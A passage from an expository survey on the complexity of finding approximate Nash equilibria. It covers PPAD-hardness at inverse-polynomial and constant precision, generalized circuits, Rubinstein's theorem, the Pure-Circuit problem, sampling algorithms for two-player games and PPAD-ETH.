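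Chen and colleagues showed that probably no algorithm can solve randomly perturbed games in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. To find an ε-equilibrium, one can change every payoff at random by up to ε/2 and then solve the new game exactly. If such an algorithm existed, this method would be a randomised FPTAS, and randomised algorithms could then solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. Hardness at an exponentially small ε is too weak for this argument, because changing the tenth decimal of each payoff might still make the hard games easy.

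### Padding a game

Chen and colleagues' construction proves hardness at ε = n⁻¹², but their theorem covers ε = n⁻ᶜ for every c > 0. For c above 12, this follows because finding an equilibrium with a smaller ε is at least as hard. For c below 12, they add useless actions to the game, which increases n without changing ε.

Suppose we want an n⁻¹²-equilibrium of a game with n actions per player, but our algorithm only achieves a slack of 1/N on games with N actions per player. We add useless actions, which always earn 0, until each player has N = n²⁴ actions, and let the original actions earn 1 against an opponent's useless action. The algorithm then finds a profile with slack n⁻²⁴ in this larger game.

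The players can use the useless actions only rarely in this profile. We can shift the payoffs, without changing anyone's incentives, so that some original action always earns at least 1/n. A useless action then earns at least 1/n less than the best original action, so the total probability of a player's useless actions is at most n × n⁻²⁴ = n⁻²³. Deleting them and rescaling the other probabilities at most doubles the slack, which leaves it far below n⁻¹².

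The enlarged game is polynomial in size but enormous, since ten actions become 10²⁴. The theorem can also sound stronger than it is. It implies, for example, that finding an equilibrium with slack n^(−0.001) is PPAD-complete. But a simple algorithm finds an equilibrium with slack 1/2, and n^(−0.001) is still 0.986 with a million actions. It falls below 1/2 only when n exceeds 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the hardness begins only with games too large for anyone to write down.

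Padding cannot raise the slack to a constant. A slack of N⁻ᶜ requires N = n^(24/c), and this exponent grows without limit as c approaches zero. Even a slack of 1/log N would require a game of exponential size. Chen and colleagues noted that their proof covers neither a constant slack nor 1/log N, and they conjectured that two-player games have a PTAS. Rubinstein's 2016 theorem refutes that conjecture if PPAD-ETH holds.

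### "There is a constant ε"

Both of Rubinstein's theorems state that there is a constant ε for which the problem is hard. This ε is fixed before the size of the game, so the same value applies to games of every size. In an inverse-polynomial result, ε depends on the size of the game and shrinks as the game grows.

Hardness at a single constant ε is enough to rule out a PTAS, because a PTAS must provide a polynomial-time algorithm for every constant ε. The problem cannot be hard at every constant, since with payoffs between 0 and 1, every strategy profile is a 1-equilibrium. Hardness at one constant implies hardness at every smaller constant, but not at larger ones.

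The size of the constant also matters. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) points out that Rubinstein's proof gives no explicit value and that the value it implies would be extremely small. His theorem therefore left open whether a fast algorithm could achieve a slack of 0.001, which Deligkas and colleagues expect would satisfy most players. If the constant were 10⁻³⁰, it would be smaller than 1/n for every game that fits in a computer. Constant hardness would still be the stronger theorem, but it would have little practical meaning without the explicit constants that *Pure-Circuit* went on to prove.

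### Games that are hard only at high precision

In sparse games, finding an ε-equilibrium is easy at any constant ε but can be hard when ε shrinks as the game grows. Chen and colleagues proved that, unless PPAD is easy, two-player games have no FPTAS even if each row and column of either player's payoff table has at most ten nonzero entries. But if both players in such a game choose uniformly among n actions, no action earns more than 10/n on average, so neither player can gain more than 10/n by switching. With 10,000 actions, uniform play is a 0.001-equilibrium.

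Games of constant rank show a similar gap, here between computing exact equilibria and having an FPTAS. Let aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ be the row and column players' payoffs when they choose actions i and j. In a zero-sum game, aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ is always zero. Kannan and Theobald, in *Games of fixed rank*, generalised this by allowing aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ to be a sum of one or more products uᵢvⱼ, where uᵢ depends only on the row player's action and vⱼ only on the column player's. The rank of the game is the smallest number of products needed. It measures how far the game is from zero-sum, which has rank 0.

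For any fixed rank, Kannan and Theobald gave an FPTAS. The case of rank 1 shows why this is possible. If player 1 uses probabilities xᵢ and player 2 uses yⱼ, the total that the two players could gain by deviating separately is

(player 1's best payoff) + (player 2's best payoff) − (Σ uᵢxᵢ)(Σ vⱼyⱼ).

This total is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Linear programming can handle everything except the product at the end, which becomes linear if we guess the value of Σ uᵢxᵢ. With payoffs between 0 and 1, we can scale the numbers so that each uᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and each vⱼ between 0 and 2. A guess within ε/2 then changes the total by at most ε, so 2/ε evenly spaced guesses are enough. For ε = 0.01, that means 200 linear programs.

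Higher ranks require more guesses. *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (Mehta, 2014) gives the running time for rank k as (L/ε)ᵏ times a polynomial in n, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the game. At rank 3, each extra binary digit of accuracy multiplies the time by 8, so a hundred extra digits multiply it by about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Mehta proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games of rank 3 or more, and described the problem as the first PPAD-hard one known to have an FPTAS. The proof starts from a two-dimensional grid with 2ⁿ points per side, encodes it in a piecewise-linear function of two variables, and turns that function into a game of rank 3. As in the three-dimensional cube, there are so few dimensions that a solution is hard to find only if the grid is exponentially fine. At a fixed accuracy, the grid has few enough cells for an algorithm to check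 them all.

At rank 1, there is only one number to find, and repeated halving reaches high precision in few steps. Adsul, Garg and colleagues (2018) show in *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* that an exact equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. Mehta left rank 2 open, and *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) still listed it as unresolved.

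The hardness of rank-3 games is therefore no obstacle to an analyst who accepts a slack of 1%. Whether PPAD-hard games are also hard to solve approximately depends on the slack at which the hardness holds.

### Irrational numbers are not the cause

Researchers expected two-player games to be easier partly because they always have a rational equilibrium, and Daskalakis and colleagues recall conjecturing in earlier papers that a polynomial-time algorithm existed. Chen and Deng's proof made such an algorithm unlikely, so these games cannot be hard because of irrational solutions.

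The hardness doesn't depend on large payoffs either. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) reviews earlier proofs that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game remains PPAD-hard when every payoff is 0 or 1, even if an inverse-polynomial slack is allowed.

Even the early digits of an exact equilibrium are hard to find. Chen and colleagues proved that, for any c > 0, finding the first (1 + c) log₂ n binary digits of each probability in some exact two-player equilibrium is as hard as finding a whole equilibrium. With n = 1,000 actions and c = 1, that is about 20 binary digits, or six decimal places. Cutting the probabilities off there and rescaling them gives an equilibrium with a slack of at most 3n⁻ᶜ, or about 0.003 in this example. This slack is inverse-polynomial, which is already hard to achieve.

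Conversely, a game can have only irrational equilibria and still be easy to solve. The quadratic formula gives the √601 equilibrium in Gambit's three-player game to any desired precision. Irrationality matters for the exact problem with three or more players, but for any ε > 0 the hardness comes from searching for an ε-equilibrium.

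## How is hardness at a constant ε proved?

Proofs of hardness at a constant ε turn End-of-Line into a game in several steps. The first step places the paths of End-of-Line inside a cube and defines a continuous function on the cube whose approximate fixed points all lie near the ends of paths. The next step builds a circuit that computes this function, and the last builds a game whose players act as the gates of the circuit. Anyone who finds an ε-equilibrium of the game can work backwards to an end of a path. Each step loses some accuracy, and the proof works at a constant ε only if the total loss does not grow with the size of the problem.

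### Circuits with cycles

The proofs use generalized circuits, which Chen and colleagues introduced. Each node has a value between 0 and 1, and each gate determines its output only to within ε. In the table, a and b are the inputs of a gate.

| Gate | Output |
|---|---|
| Constant ζ | ζ ± ε |
| Scaling by ζ | ζa ± ε |
| Copy | a ± ε |
| Addition | min(a + b, 1) ± ε |
| Subtraction | max(a − b, 0) ± ε |
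| Comparison "a < b" | At least 1 − ε if a < b − ε, at most ε if a > b + ε, otherwise anything |
| NOT | At least 1 − ε if a ≤ ε, at most ε if a ≥ 1 − ε, otherwise anything |

AND and OR gates follow the same pattern as NOT. They treat values up to ε as false and values from 1 − ε as true.

Unlike ordinary circuits, generalized circuits may contain cycles, so we can't compute the values one gate at a time. A solution is any assignment of values that satisfies every gate. For example, suppose a constant gate outputs 1, a scaling gate outputs x/2, and a subtraction gate sets x to the first output minus the second. The exact solution is x = 2/3. If each gate may be off by up to 0.01, then x = 1 − x/2 ± 0.03, so x is within 0.02 of 2/3.

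The same idea works for any function f that the gates can compute. The circuit computes f(x) from the nodes that hold a point x, then copies the result back into those nodes. In every solution, x is therefore an approximate fixed point of f.

Daskalakis and colleagues call the comparison gate brittle because it may output anything when its inputs are nearly equal. No game could imitate an exact comparison, because every game has an equilibrium, while a circuit with exact comparisons may have no solution. Suppose a gate outputs 1 when x < 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and its output is fed back into x. An x below 1/2 would have to equal 1, and an x of 1/2 or more would have to equal 0, so no value of x works. With a brittle comparison, x = 1/2 is a solution because the gate may output 1/2.

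### Players as gates

In the game, each node of the circuit becomes a player with actions 0 and 1, and the probability of action 1 is the value of the node. Daskalakis and colleagues designed a small game for each type of gate. For scaling by a fixed number α between 0 and 1, they use an input player, an output player and a helper:

- The helper earns α from action 0 if the input player chooses 1, and earns 1 from action 1 if the output player chooses 1. The helper's other payoffs are zero.
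- The output player earns 1 for choosing a different action from the helper, and 0 otherwise.

Let x and y be the probabilities that the input and output players, respectively, choose action 1. The helper's expected payoff is αx from action 0 and y from action 1. Suppose ε < 1 and the players are in a well-supported ε-equilibrium, where every action a player uses has an expected payoff within ε of that player's best.

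If y were greater than αx + ε, the helper would have to choose action 1 with certainty. The output player would then earn 1 from action 0 and nothing from action 1, so y would be 0, a contradiction. If y were less than αx − ε, the helper would choose action 0 with certainty, and y would be 1, which is again a contradiction. Therefore

y = αx ± ε.

The slack of ε allowed to the players leads to an error of up to ε in the gate's output. For instance, if α = 1/2, x = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, the output player chooses action 1 with probability between 0.29 and 0.31, where an exact gate would give αx = 0.3.

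Changing what the helper earns from action 0 gives the other arithmetic gates. If that payoff is always ζ, the output player's probability is ζ, and if it is the sum of two input players' probabilities, the game performs addition. The helper in an addition game can earn up to 2, so scaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 doubles the gate error for a given slack. A comparison is simpler, because a player who earns a from action 0 and b from action 1 must choose 1 if b exceeds a by more than ε, and 0 if a exceeds b by more than ε. If a and b differ by at most ε, the player may mix in any way, which makes the comparison brittle.

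The input player's payoffs don't depend on the helper or the output player, so the output of one gate can serve as the input of another. The small games can therefore be joined into a large game that contains the whole circuit, including its cycles. Each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, so the large game is a polymatrix game.

The players also have few neighbours. The helper in an addition game interacts with two input players and one output player. A player who represents a node interacts with the helper that determines the node's value and with one helper for each gate that takes the node as an input. If each node is an input to at most two gates, each player has at most three neighbours.

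Rubinstein mentions a more direct construction, from Eran Shmaya's blog, that needs no helpers. Each node's player chooses a number from a fine grid between 0 and 1 and loses the square of the difference between it and the gate's correct output. The expected loss is smallest at the grid number nearest the average correct output. This works for many more types of gate, but the players need more than two actions, and a player's payoff can depend on two inputs jointly, so the result is generally not a polymatrix game.

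### Why the first proofs needed a tiny ε

The small games of Daskalakis and colleagues already work at a constant ε, but their proof needed an exponentially small ε because of the function the game had to compute.

In their finely divided three-dimensional cube, this function moves the centre of each small cube, with sides of length 2⁻ⁿ, by one of four displacements:

(d, 0, 0), (0, d, 0), (0, 0, d) and (−d, −d, −d), where d = 2⁻²ⁿ.

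Between the centres, the function blends the displacements of neighbouring small cubes. The blend can be zero only where it includes all four displacements, so every fixed point lies near a place where all four kinds of small cube meet. Most of the cube has the displacement (−d, −d, −d). The paths of End-of-Line become lines through the cube, and small cubes with the other three displacements surround each line. All four kinds meet only at the ends of these lines. The known start of a path lies near the boundary, where the displacements are arranged so that it creates no fixed point.

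For 300-bit labels, the construction needs n = 304, so d is about 10⁻¹⁸³. A gate error larger than d could hide the displacement completely.

Reading the coordinates is just as demanding. The circuits S and P, which give the next and previous nodes on a path, work on binary labels, so the game has to convert probabilities into bits. It can compare a coordinate with 1/2, subtract 1/2 if the coordinate is larger, compare the remainder with 1/4, and so on. The last comparison must distinguish numbers only 2⁻ⁿ apart.

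Near the boundary between two small cubes, the brittle comparisons can also produce meaningless bits. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore compute the displacement at many points close to the original one and average the results. Most of these points are far enough from a boundary for the bits to be correct.

Errors also accumulate from gate to gate. A value that passes through 100 copy gates, each with an error of 0.01, can end up anywhere between 0 and 1. When ε is exponentially small, the total error stays small even over a polynomial number of gates, but at a constant ε the proof has to prevent the errors from adding up.

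### What more dimensions gained

Chen, Deng and Teng's *Computing Nash Equilibria* (2006) introduced a coarse grid in many dimensions, which raised the slack from exponentially small to inverse-polynomial. But Rubinstein points out that their function would not give hardness at a constant ε, even with many players. In n dimensions, the function has n + 1 displacements. The first n each raise one coordinate, and the last lowers all of them. An exact fixed point needs a blend of all n + 1, but an equal blend of the first n raises each coordinate by only 1/n of a full step. With 1,000 dimensions, the function then moves a point by only a thousandth of a step in each coordinate, even if the point is nowhere near the end of a path.

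Averaging over nearby points is also harder in many dimensions, because different sample points can lie close to boundaries in different dimensions, and many of them may then give wrong answers. Chen and colleagues therefore use a polynomial number of sample points. All of them must stay close to the original point, so the gaps between them become polynomially small, and so do the permitted gate errors.

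### Rubinstein's theorem

Rubinstein overcame both difficulties. In the 2015 version of the theorem, there is a constant ε > 0 for which finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polymatrix games where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. This holds even if the graph of interactions is bipartite, meaning that the players form two groups and each player interacts only with members of the other group.

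The players who represent nodes make up one group and the helpers the other. The theorem covers both ordinary and well-supported ε-equilibria. An earlier version required well-supported equilibria and allowed much more complicated games, in which any polynomial-time computation could determine the payoffs.

The proof first draws the paths of End-of-Line along the edges of a cube with 2n + 1 dimensions. Each corner is a string of 2n + 1 bits, which consists of a current label u, a next label v and a control bit b. While b = 0, the path changes v into the successor of u, one bit at a time. It then sets b to 1, copies v into u one bit at a time, and sets b back to 0. In the eight-node example, where an arrow runs from 000 to 101, this becomes

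(000, 000, 0) → (000, 100, 0) → (000, 101, 0) → (000, 101, 1) → (100, 101, 1) → (101, 101, 1) → (101, 101, 0).

Each step changes one bit and so follows one edge of a seven-dimensional cube. The new paths never cross, and their ends correspond to the ends of the original ones.

The next step turns these paths into a continuous function f. It uses a construction that Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis devised to show that algorithms which only evaluate a function need exponentially many evaluations to find a fixed point. The function acts on a solid cube with one extra dimension, divided into subcubes with sides of 1/6, whatever the value of n. Each corner in the paths' cube corresponds to one subcube in the central region, and each path becomes a tube that runs through a series of subcubes. Outside the tubes in this region, f moves every point "upwards", in the direction of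 the extra dimension. On the face between two subcubes of a tube, the direction depends on how far the point is from the centre:

| Distance from the centre | Direction in which f moves the point |
|---|---|
| 0 | Forwards along the path |
| 1/48 | Towards the centre |
| 1/24 | Backwards along the path |
| 1/12 (the edge of the face) | Upwards, as outside the tube |

At distances in between, f blends the two nearest directions. (Distance here means the largest difference in any one coordinate.)

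These blends cannot cancel out, because neighbouring rows of the table move different coordinates. For example, a blend of 30% forwards and 70% towards the centre moves some coordinate by 70% of a full step. Some coordinate always moves by at least half a full step, unlike in Chen and colleagues' function, which blends n displacements.

The interior of the subcubes needs more care, but there too f moves every point by at least 1/88 in some coordinate, except near the end of a path. At the known start, f behaves as if a tube entered from above, so no fixed point appears there. Any point that f moves by less than 1/88 in every coordinate therefore gives a solution to End-of-Line, and finding such a point is PPAD-hard. Moving a point changes f by at most 80 times the distance moved, and neither 80 nor 1/88 depends on n.

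### Computing with inaccurate gates

The circuit for f must also tolerate a constant error in each gate. In the central region, each coordinate that corresponds to a bit of the path is divided only at 1/2, so one comparison per coordinate identifies the subcube. AND, OR and NOT gates then determine whether a path passes through the subcube and in which direction. Errors don't accumulate along long chains of these gates, because every gate outputs at least 1 − ε for true and at most ε for false.

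Computing the displacement requires multiplication, but generalized circuits have no multiplication gate. A polymatrix game cannot provide one directly, because no player's payoff contains the product of two neighbours' probabilities. To multiply a by b, Rubinstein compares a with √ε, 2√ε, 3√ε and so on, and adds √ε × b for each of these numbers that is below a. The total is ab, up to an error of 4√ε. With ε = 0.0001, this takes 100 comparisons and the error is at most 0.04. The number of gates depends on ε but not on n, so the errors do not grow with n.

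Brittle comparisons can still give wrong results near the face between two subcubes. Rubinstein computes the displacement at 1/√ε points, each obtained from the last by adding 6ε to every coordinate, and takes the average. Any given coordinate is within ε of 1/2 at no more than one of these points. Two points can therefore give wrong results only if two different coordinates are close to 1/2, which puts the points near a place where several faces meet. At such places f always moves points upwards, so the circuit doesn't need to know which subcube they are in. Everywhere else, at most one point gives a wrong result. With ε = 0.0001, that is one point in 100, so a constant number of points is enough.

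The last difficulty is that many gates may need the same value, while the theorem allows each player only three neighbours. Daskalakis and colleagues distribute the value through a branching tree of copy gates, but the error grows with the depth of the tree. Rubinstein instead compares the value with a fixed list of thresholds, which turns it into a row of true-or-false values. A tree of NOT gates copies this row without accumulating errors, and has an even number of levels so that the copies are not inverted. Rubinstein then converts each copy back into a number.

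These steps also show why the constant is so small. A solution of the circuit with error ε gives a point that f moves by up to about ε^(1/4). For this distance to be less than 1/88, ε must be below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Limiting the number of gates that use each node roughly squares the permitted error, and so does the conversion from well-supported to ordinary equilibria. The final constant is therefore about 10⁻³¹, even if all the constant factors in these steps equal 1.

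### Solutions that fail at a larger ε

An equilibrium that meets a strict accuracy requirement also meets every looser one. Schuldenzucker and Seuken (2019), in *Monotonic and Non-Monotonic Solution Concepts for Generalized Circuits*, pointed out that this is not true of solutions to generalized circuits, and that earlier proofs had overlooked this.

An assignment that is a solution at one ε may not be a solution at a larger ε. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) gives the example of a NOT gate with input 0.18 and output 0.5. At ε = 1/6, the input is neither false nor true, so any output is allowed. At ε = 0.2, the input counts as false, so the output must be at least 0.8 and the assignment is not a solution.

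A larger ε allows more outputs for a given true or false input, but it also makes more inputs count as true or false. AND and OR gates have the same problem, but comparison gates do not, because a larger ε makes fewer pairs of inputs count as clearly different.

This affects any proof that moves from one ε to another. To limit the number of gates that use each node, Rubinstein's proof modifies the circuit. It takes a solution of the modified circuit with error ε′, which is roughly ε², and reads off values meant to solve the original circuit with error ε. Suppose ε = 0.01, ε′ = 0.0001, and the modified circuit keeps one of the original NOT gates. If the gate's input is 0.005, the modified circuit allows an output of 0.5, but the original circuit requires at least 0.99. The values may therefore not solve the original circuit.

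Chen and colleagues' proof has a gap in its padding argument for circuits. For a circuit with K nodes, the argument shows that errors of K⁻⁵, K⁻⁷ and other odd powers are no harder to achieve than K⁻³. It was meant to cover K⁻⁴ too, but that step assumes that any solution at K⁻⁵ is also a solution at K⁻⁴. Daskalakis and colleagues' proof is unaffected because its logic gates react only to inputs of exactly 0 or 1.

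Schuldenzucker and Seuken repaired the proofs by making the logic gates stronger. Their NOT gate must output at least 1 − ε whenever its input is below 1/2 − ε, and at most ε whenever its input is above 1/2 + ε. A larger ε now constrains fewer inputs and allows more outputs for each, so every solution remains a solution as ε grows. AND and OR change in the same way.

Schuldenzucker and Seuken showed that the stronger gates, which could have made the circuits harder to imitate in a game, can be built from the other gates. NOT a is the comparison "a < 1/2". OR compares each input with 1/2, adds the two results, and compares the sum with 1/2. If each gate used in these constructions has an error of at most ε/2, the combination meets the stronger requirement at ε. For example, the constant gate gives 1/2 ± ε/2 and the comparison may be undecided within another ε/2, so NOT is reliable for any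 input more than ε away from 1/2.

Logic gates are therefore redundant, and finding solutions remains PPAD-complete at a small constant ε without them. The earlier theorems all hold with the stronger gates and a small change to how Rubinstein's circuit distributes values. Schuldenzucker and Seuken call the gaps technical and show how a more careful argument with the original gates also closes them.

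### Pure-Circuit

Deligkas and colleagues found a much simpler way to prove hardness at a constant ε. They replaced generalized circuits with a problem called Pure-Circuit, in which every node has the value 0, 1 or ⊥. The symbol ⊥ stands for any value strictly between 0 and 1, and carries no information. Pure-Circuit has no ε, and corresponds roughly to a generalized circuit with an error close to 1, where an output that should be 0 can be almost anything except 1.

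Like generalized circuits, these circuits may contain cycles, and the task is to find values that satisfy every gate. One version of the problem uses three gates:

| Gate | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0 | 1 |
| | 1 | 0 |
| | ⊥ | Anything |
| OR | At least one 1 | 1 |
| | Both 0 | 0 |
| | Any other pair | Anything |
| PURIFY | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| | ⊥ | At least one of the two outputs is 0 or 1 |

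The value ⊥ guarantees that a solution exists. For example, three NOT gates in a cycle have no solution in 0s and 1s, but setting every node to ⊥ satisfies them. Without PURIFY gates, the problem would be trivial, because this assignment would satisfy any circuit. PURIFY rules it out by requiring at least one of the gate's outputs to be 0 or 1, even when its input is ⊥.

Two brittle comparisons can implement PURIFY. For example, one can test whether a value is above 0.3 and the other whether it is above 0.7. If the errors are small enough, the value can't be close to both thresholds, so at least one comparison outputs a proper bit. PURIFY is easy to imitate in a game because it doesn't specify which output is a proper bit or what that bit is.

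The OR gate must also output 1 whenever one input is 1, even if the other is ⊥. Deligkas and colleagues call this property robustness and show that without it the problem can be solved in polynomial time, even with PURIFY gates.

The proof that Pure-Circuit is PPAD-hard starts from a problem on a grid with N dimensions and M points along each side. A circuit gives every grid point N labels, one for each coordinate, and each label is + or −. The label for a coordinate is + wherever that coordinate has its lowest value and − wherever it has its highest. The task is to find a group of points, no two more than one step apart in any coordinate, in which every coordinate is labelled + at one point and − at another. This is a discrete version of finding a fixed point, with the labels as directions of movement, and it is PPAD-hard even when M is small.

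Pure-Circuit represents each coordinate by M nodes, and the number of 1s gives its value. The reduction then has four stages:

1. Trees of PURIFY gates make 3NM² copies of the point. In each tree, ⊥ can survive along only one branch, so at most NM copies contain a ⊥.
2. Logic gates compute the labels of every copy, with 1 for + and 0 for −. The labels are correct for all copies without a ⊥.
3. For each coordinate, AND and OR gates sort the labels, with AND giving the smaller of two values and OR the larger. Robustness ensures that the 0s end up at the start of the list and the 1s at the end, with any meaningless values close together in between.
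4. The circuit selects M widely spaced entries from each list and copies them back into the nodes for that coordinate.

With N = 10 and M = 8, there are 1,920 copies, and at most 80 of them contain a ⊥. The selected entries are numbers 160, 320 and so on up to 1,280. The meaningless values span at most 80 consecutive entries, so at most one selected entry can be ⊥. The copies without a ⊥ therefore differ by at most 1 in each coordinate, so they are close enough to be a solution.

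They must also have both labels for every coordinate. Suppose they all had + for some coordinate. The sorted list would then consist almost entirely of 1s, and every selected entry would be 1. Copying these entries back would give the coordinate its highest value, where the label is −, which is a contradiction. If they all had −, the coordinate would likewise get its lowest value, where the label is +.

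### Turning PURIFY into a game

A polymatrix game can encode a Pure-Circuit instance with one player for each node and no auxiliary players. Each player has two actions, zero and one. Choosing zero with certainty represents the value 0, choosing one with certainty represents 1, and any mixture represents ⊥. Each player's payoffs depend only on the inputs of the gate that determines the player's node.

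For a PURIFY gate with input u and outputs v and w, Deligkas and colleagues use these payoffs:

- Player v earns 1/3 for zero if u chooses zero, and 1 for one if u chooses one.
- Player w earns 1 for zero if u chooses zero, and 1/3 for one if u chooses one.

All other payoffs are 0. If u chooses one with probability q, the expected payoffs are:

| | q = 0 | q = 1/2 | q = 1 | Any q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
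| v chooses zero | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | (1 − q)/3 |
| v chooses one | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | q |
| w chooses zero | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 − q |
| w chooses one | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | q/3 |

In a well-supported ε-equilibrium, a player can mix only if its two actions have payoffs within ε of each other. This requires q to be within 3ε/4 of 1/4 for v and within 3ε/4 of 3/4 for w. With ε = 0.1, v can mix only when q is between 0.175 and 0.325, and w only when q is between 0.675 and 0.825. If ε is below 1/3, these ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the players makes a definite choice. The ranges also exclude 0 and 1, and the table shows that both players copy u when u makes a definite choice. The game therefore meets every requirement of PURIFY.

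For NOT, the output player earns 1 for choosing the opposite of the input player's action. Deligkas and colleagues also give a game for AND, and swapping the two actions turns it into a game for OR. In the OR game, choosing one earns the output player 1/2 for each input player who chooses one, and choosing zero earns 1/6 for each input player who chooses zero. If both input players choose zero, choosing zero earns 1/3 and choosing one earns nothing. If either input player chooses one, choosing one earns at least 1/2 and choosing zero at most 1/6, whatever the other input player does. The better action earns at least 1/3 more in both cases, so the game works for any ε below 1/3.

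Pure-Circuit has no ε of its own, so the proof loses accuracy only in this last step. It therefore reaches explicit constants instead of something like 10⁻³¹, and it avoids the problem of moving from one ε to another. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos start from Pure-Circuit for the same reason, and prove separately for each constant ε below 1/6 that generalized circuits are PPAD-hard.

The proof needs another step for ordinary ε-equilibria, because a player may occasionally choose a much worse action. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 must then count as 0 or 1, and each gate could move them further from those values. Deligkas and colleagues add a chain of NOT gates after each gate to push them back toward 0 or 1. If a player's better action has an expected payoff g higher than the worse one, the player can choose the worse one with probability at most ε/g, since otherwise the average loss would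 exceed ε. For the next player in the chain, the difference in expected payoff is therefore at least 1 − 2ε/g.

With ε = 0.05, for example, a lead of 0.3 grows to at least 0.67 after one NOT gate, 0.85 after two and 0.88 after three. Over these three gates, the upper bound on the probability of the worse action falls from 17% to 6%. The length of the chain depends on ε but not on the size of the circuit, and an even number of NOT gates leaves the value unchanged.

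## Why are two-player games different at a constant ε?

For any constant ε, an algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game in quasi-polynomial time, far faster than any known method for End-of-Line. If the two-player problem were PPAD-complete at a constant ε, every problem in PPAD could be solved in quasi-polynomial time. Few researchers expect this, so they prove lower bounds for two players by assuming PPAD-ETH instead. These bounds rule out any algorithm much faster than the known one.

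### A small sample of an equilibrium

Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in *Playing Large Games Using Simple Strategies* (2003) that every two-player game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player picks at random from a short list of actions, possibly with repeats. The list needs only s entries, where s is any whole number with

s ≥ 12 ln n/ε².

To see why, take an exact equilibrium in which the players use mixed strategies x and y. Draw s actions independently from x, and let X be the strategy that picks one of these draws at random. If s = 5 and the draws are actions 3, 7, 7, 1 and 3, then X uses actions 3 and 7 with probability 2/5 each and action 1 with probability 1/5. Construct Y from y in the same way.

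Now fix one of player 1's actions. Its expected payoff against Y is the average of s independent payoffs, one for each draw from y. Each lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value is what the action earns against y. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that such an average misses its expected value by more than t:

2e^(−2st²).

For t = ε/2 and s ≥ 12 ln n/ε², this is at most 2/n⁶. The two players have 2n actions in total, so the probability that any of the 2n averages is off by more than ε/2 is at most 4/n⁵. This is less than 1 for n ≥ 2, so at least one pair of samples has every average within ε/2.

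That pair is an ε-equilibrium. Let v be player 1's payoff in the exact equilibrium. Every action in X comes from the support of x, so it earns v against y and at least v − ε/2 against Y. No action earns more than v against y, so none earns more than v + ε/2 against Y. Every action player 1 uses is therefore within ε of the best response, and the same holds for player 2, so the pair is even a well-supported ε-equilibrium.

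The algorithm goes through all pairs of lists of length s and uses the payoff table to check whether each pair gives an ε-equilibrium. The proof guarantees that some pair does, so the algorithm does not need to start from an exact equilibrium. There are n²ˢ pairs, or about n^(24 ln n/ε²). For a constant ε, the exponent grows like log n, so the running time is quasi-polynomial.

In a two-player game, the rounding argument for ε-equilibria needed probabilities with a denominator of n/ε. For a million actions and ε = 0.1, that is ten million, while a sample needs only 16,579 draws. But searching every possible sample is not practical. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the sample size s is about 8,290, which is more than the number of actions, so the theorem does not limit how many actions the players use. Ignoring the order of the draws, each player has more than 10¹³⁰⁰ possible samples but only about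 10³⁰¹ possible supports, so it would be quicker to try every pair of supports with linear programming, which also gives an exact equilibrium. The sample is this large partly because of the constant 12. The proof above works for any s greater than 2 ln(4n)/ε², but that still requires 1,659 draws.

Small supports also give quasi-polynomial algorithms for three players, or any other fixed number, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. Sampling stops helping when the number of players grows and the game has a short description. In a polymatrix game with m players and two actions each, sampling s actions per player leaves s + 1 possible probabilities for each player's first action. There are then (s + 1)ᵐ profiles to try, which is exponential in the length of the description.

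### What PPAD-completeness would imply

Suppose finding a 0.01-equilibrium of a two-player game were PPAD-complete. A polynomial-time reduction would then turn any End-of-Line problem whose circuits have total size r into a game with at most rᶜ actions, for some constant c. The sampling algorithm would find a 0.01-equilibrium of that game in time r^(O(log r)), and the reduction would convert this equilibrium into an end of a path.

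Ignoring constants in the exponent, solving the problem for circuits of size one million would take about 10¹²⁰ steps, compared with more than 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a search that takes 2ʳ steps. Both are infeasible, but most complexity theorists don't believe such a large speedup is possible. Algorithms that only query the circuits provably need exponential time, so any algorithm this fast would have to exploit the circuits' internal structure.

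This leaves room for a lower bound, but an ordinary PPAD-hardness proof cannot supply it. Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein therefore proposed an assumption about the actual running time. PPAD-ETH states that, for some constant c, End-of-Line with circuits of size r requires time of at least about

2^(r/(log r)ᶜ).

Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, if this is true, there is a constant ε for which finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game takes time n^((log n)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. Apart from that term, the bound matches the running time of the sampling algorithm. He described a quasi-polynomial lower bound as the strongest result one could hope to prove, given what is known about complexity.

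The reduction turns circuits of size r into a game with about 2^√r actions per player. For such a game, log n is about √r, so

n^(log n) = 2^((log n)²) ≈ 2ʳ.

An algorithm much faster than n^(log n) would therefore solve End-of-Line much faster than 2ʳ. Writing down the game takes roughly 2^√r time, which is negligible compared with 2ʳ. But this is more than polynomial, so the reduction does not prove PPAD-completeness.

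### Birthday repetition

The square root comes from an idea called birthday repetition. We start with a polymatrix game that has m players on each of two sides. Each player has two actions and at most three neighbours, all on the other side. We want Alice to play for everyone on one side and Bob for everyone on the other.

If Alice and Bob each choose one player at a time, together with an action for that player, they pick two neighbours with probability only about 3/m. Each interaction contributes so little to their expected payoffs that the slack must shrink as m grows for the interactions to have any effect. The same problem limited Chen and colleagues to an inverse-polynomial slack.

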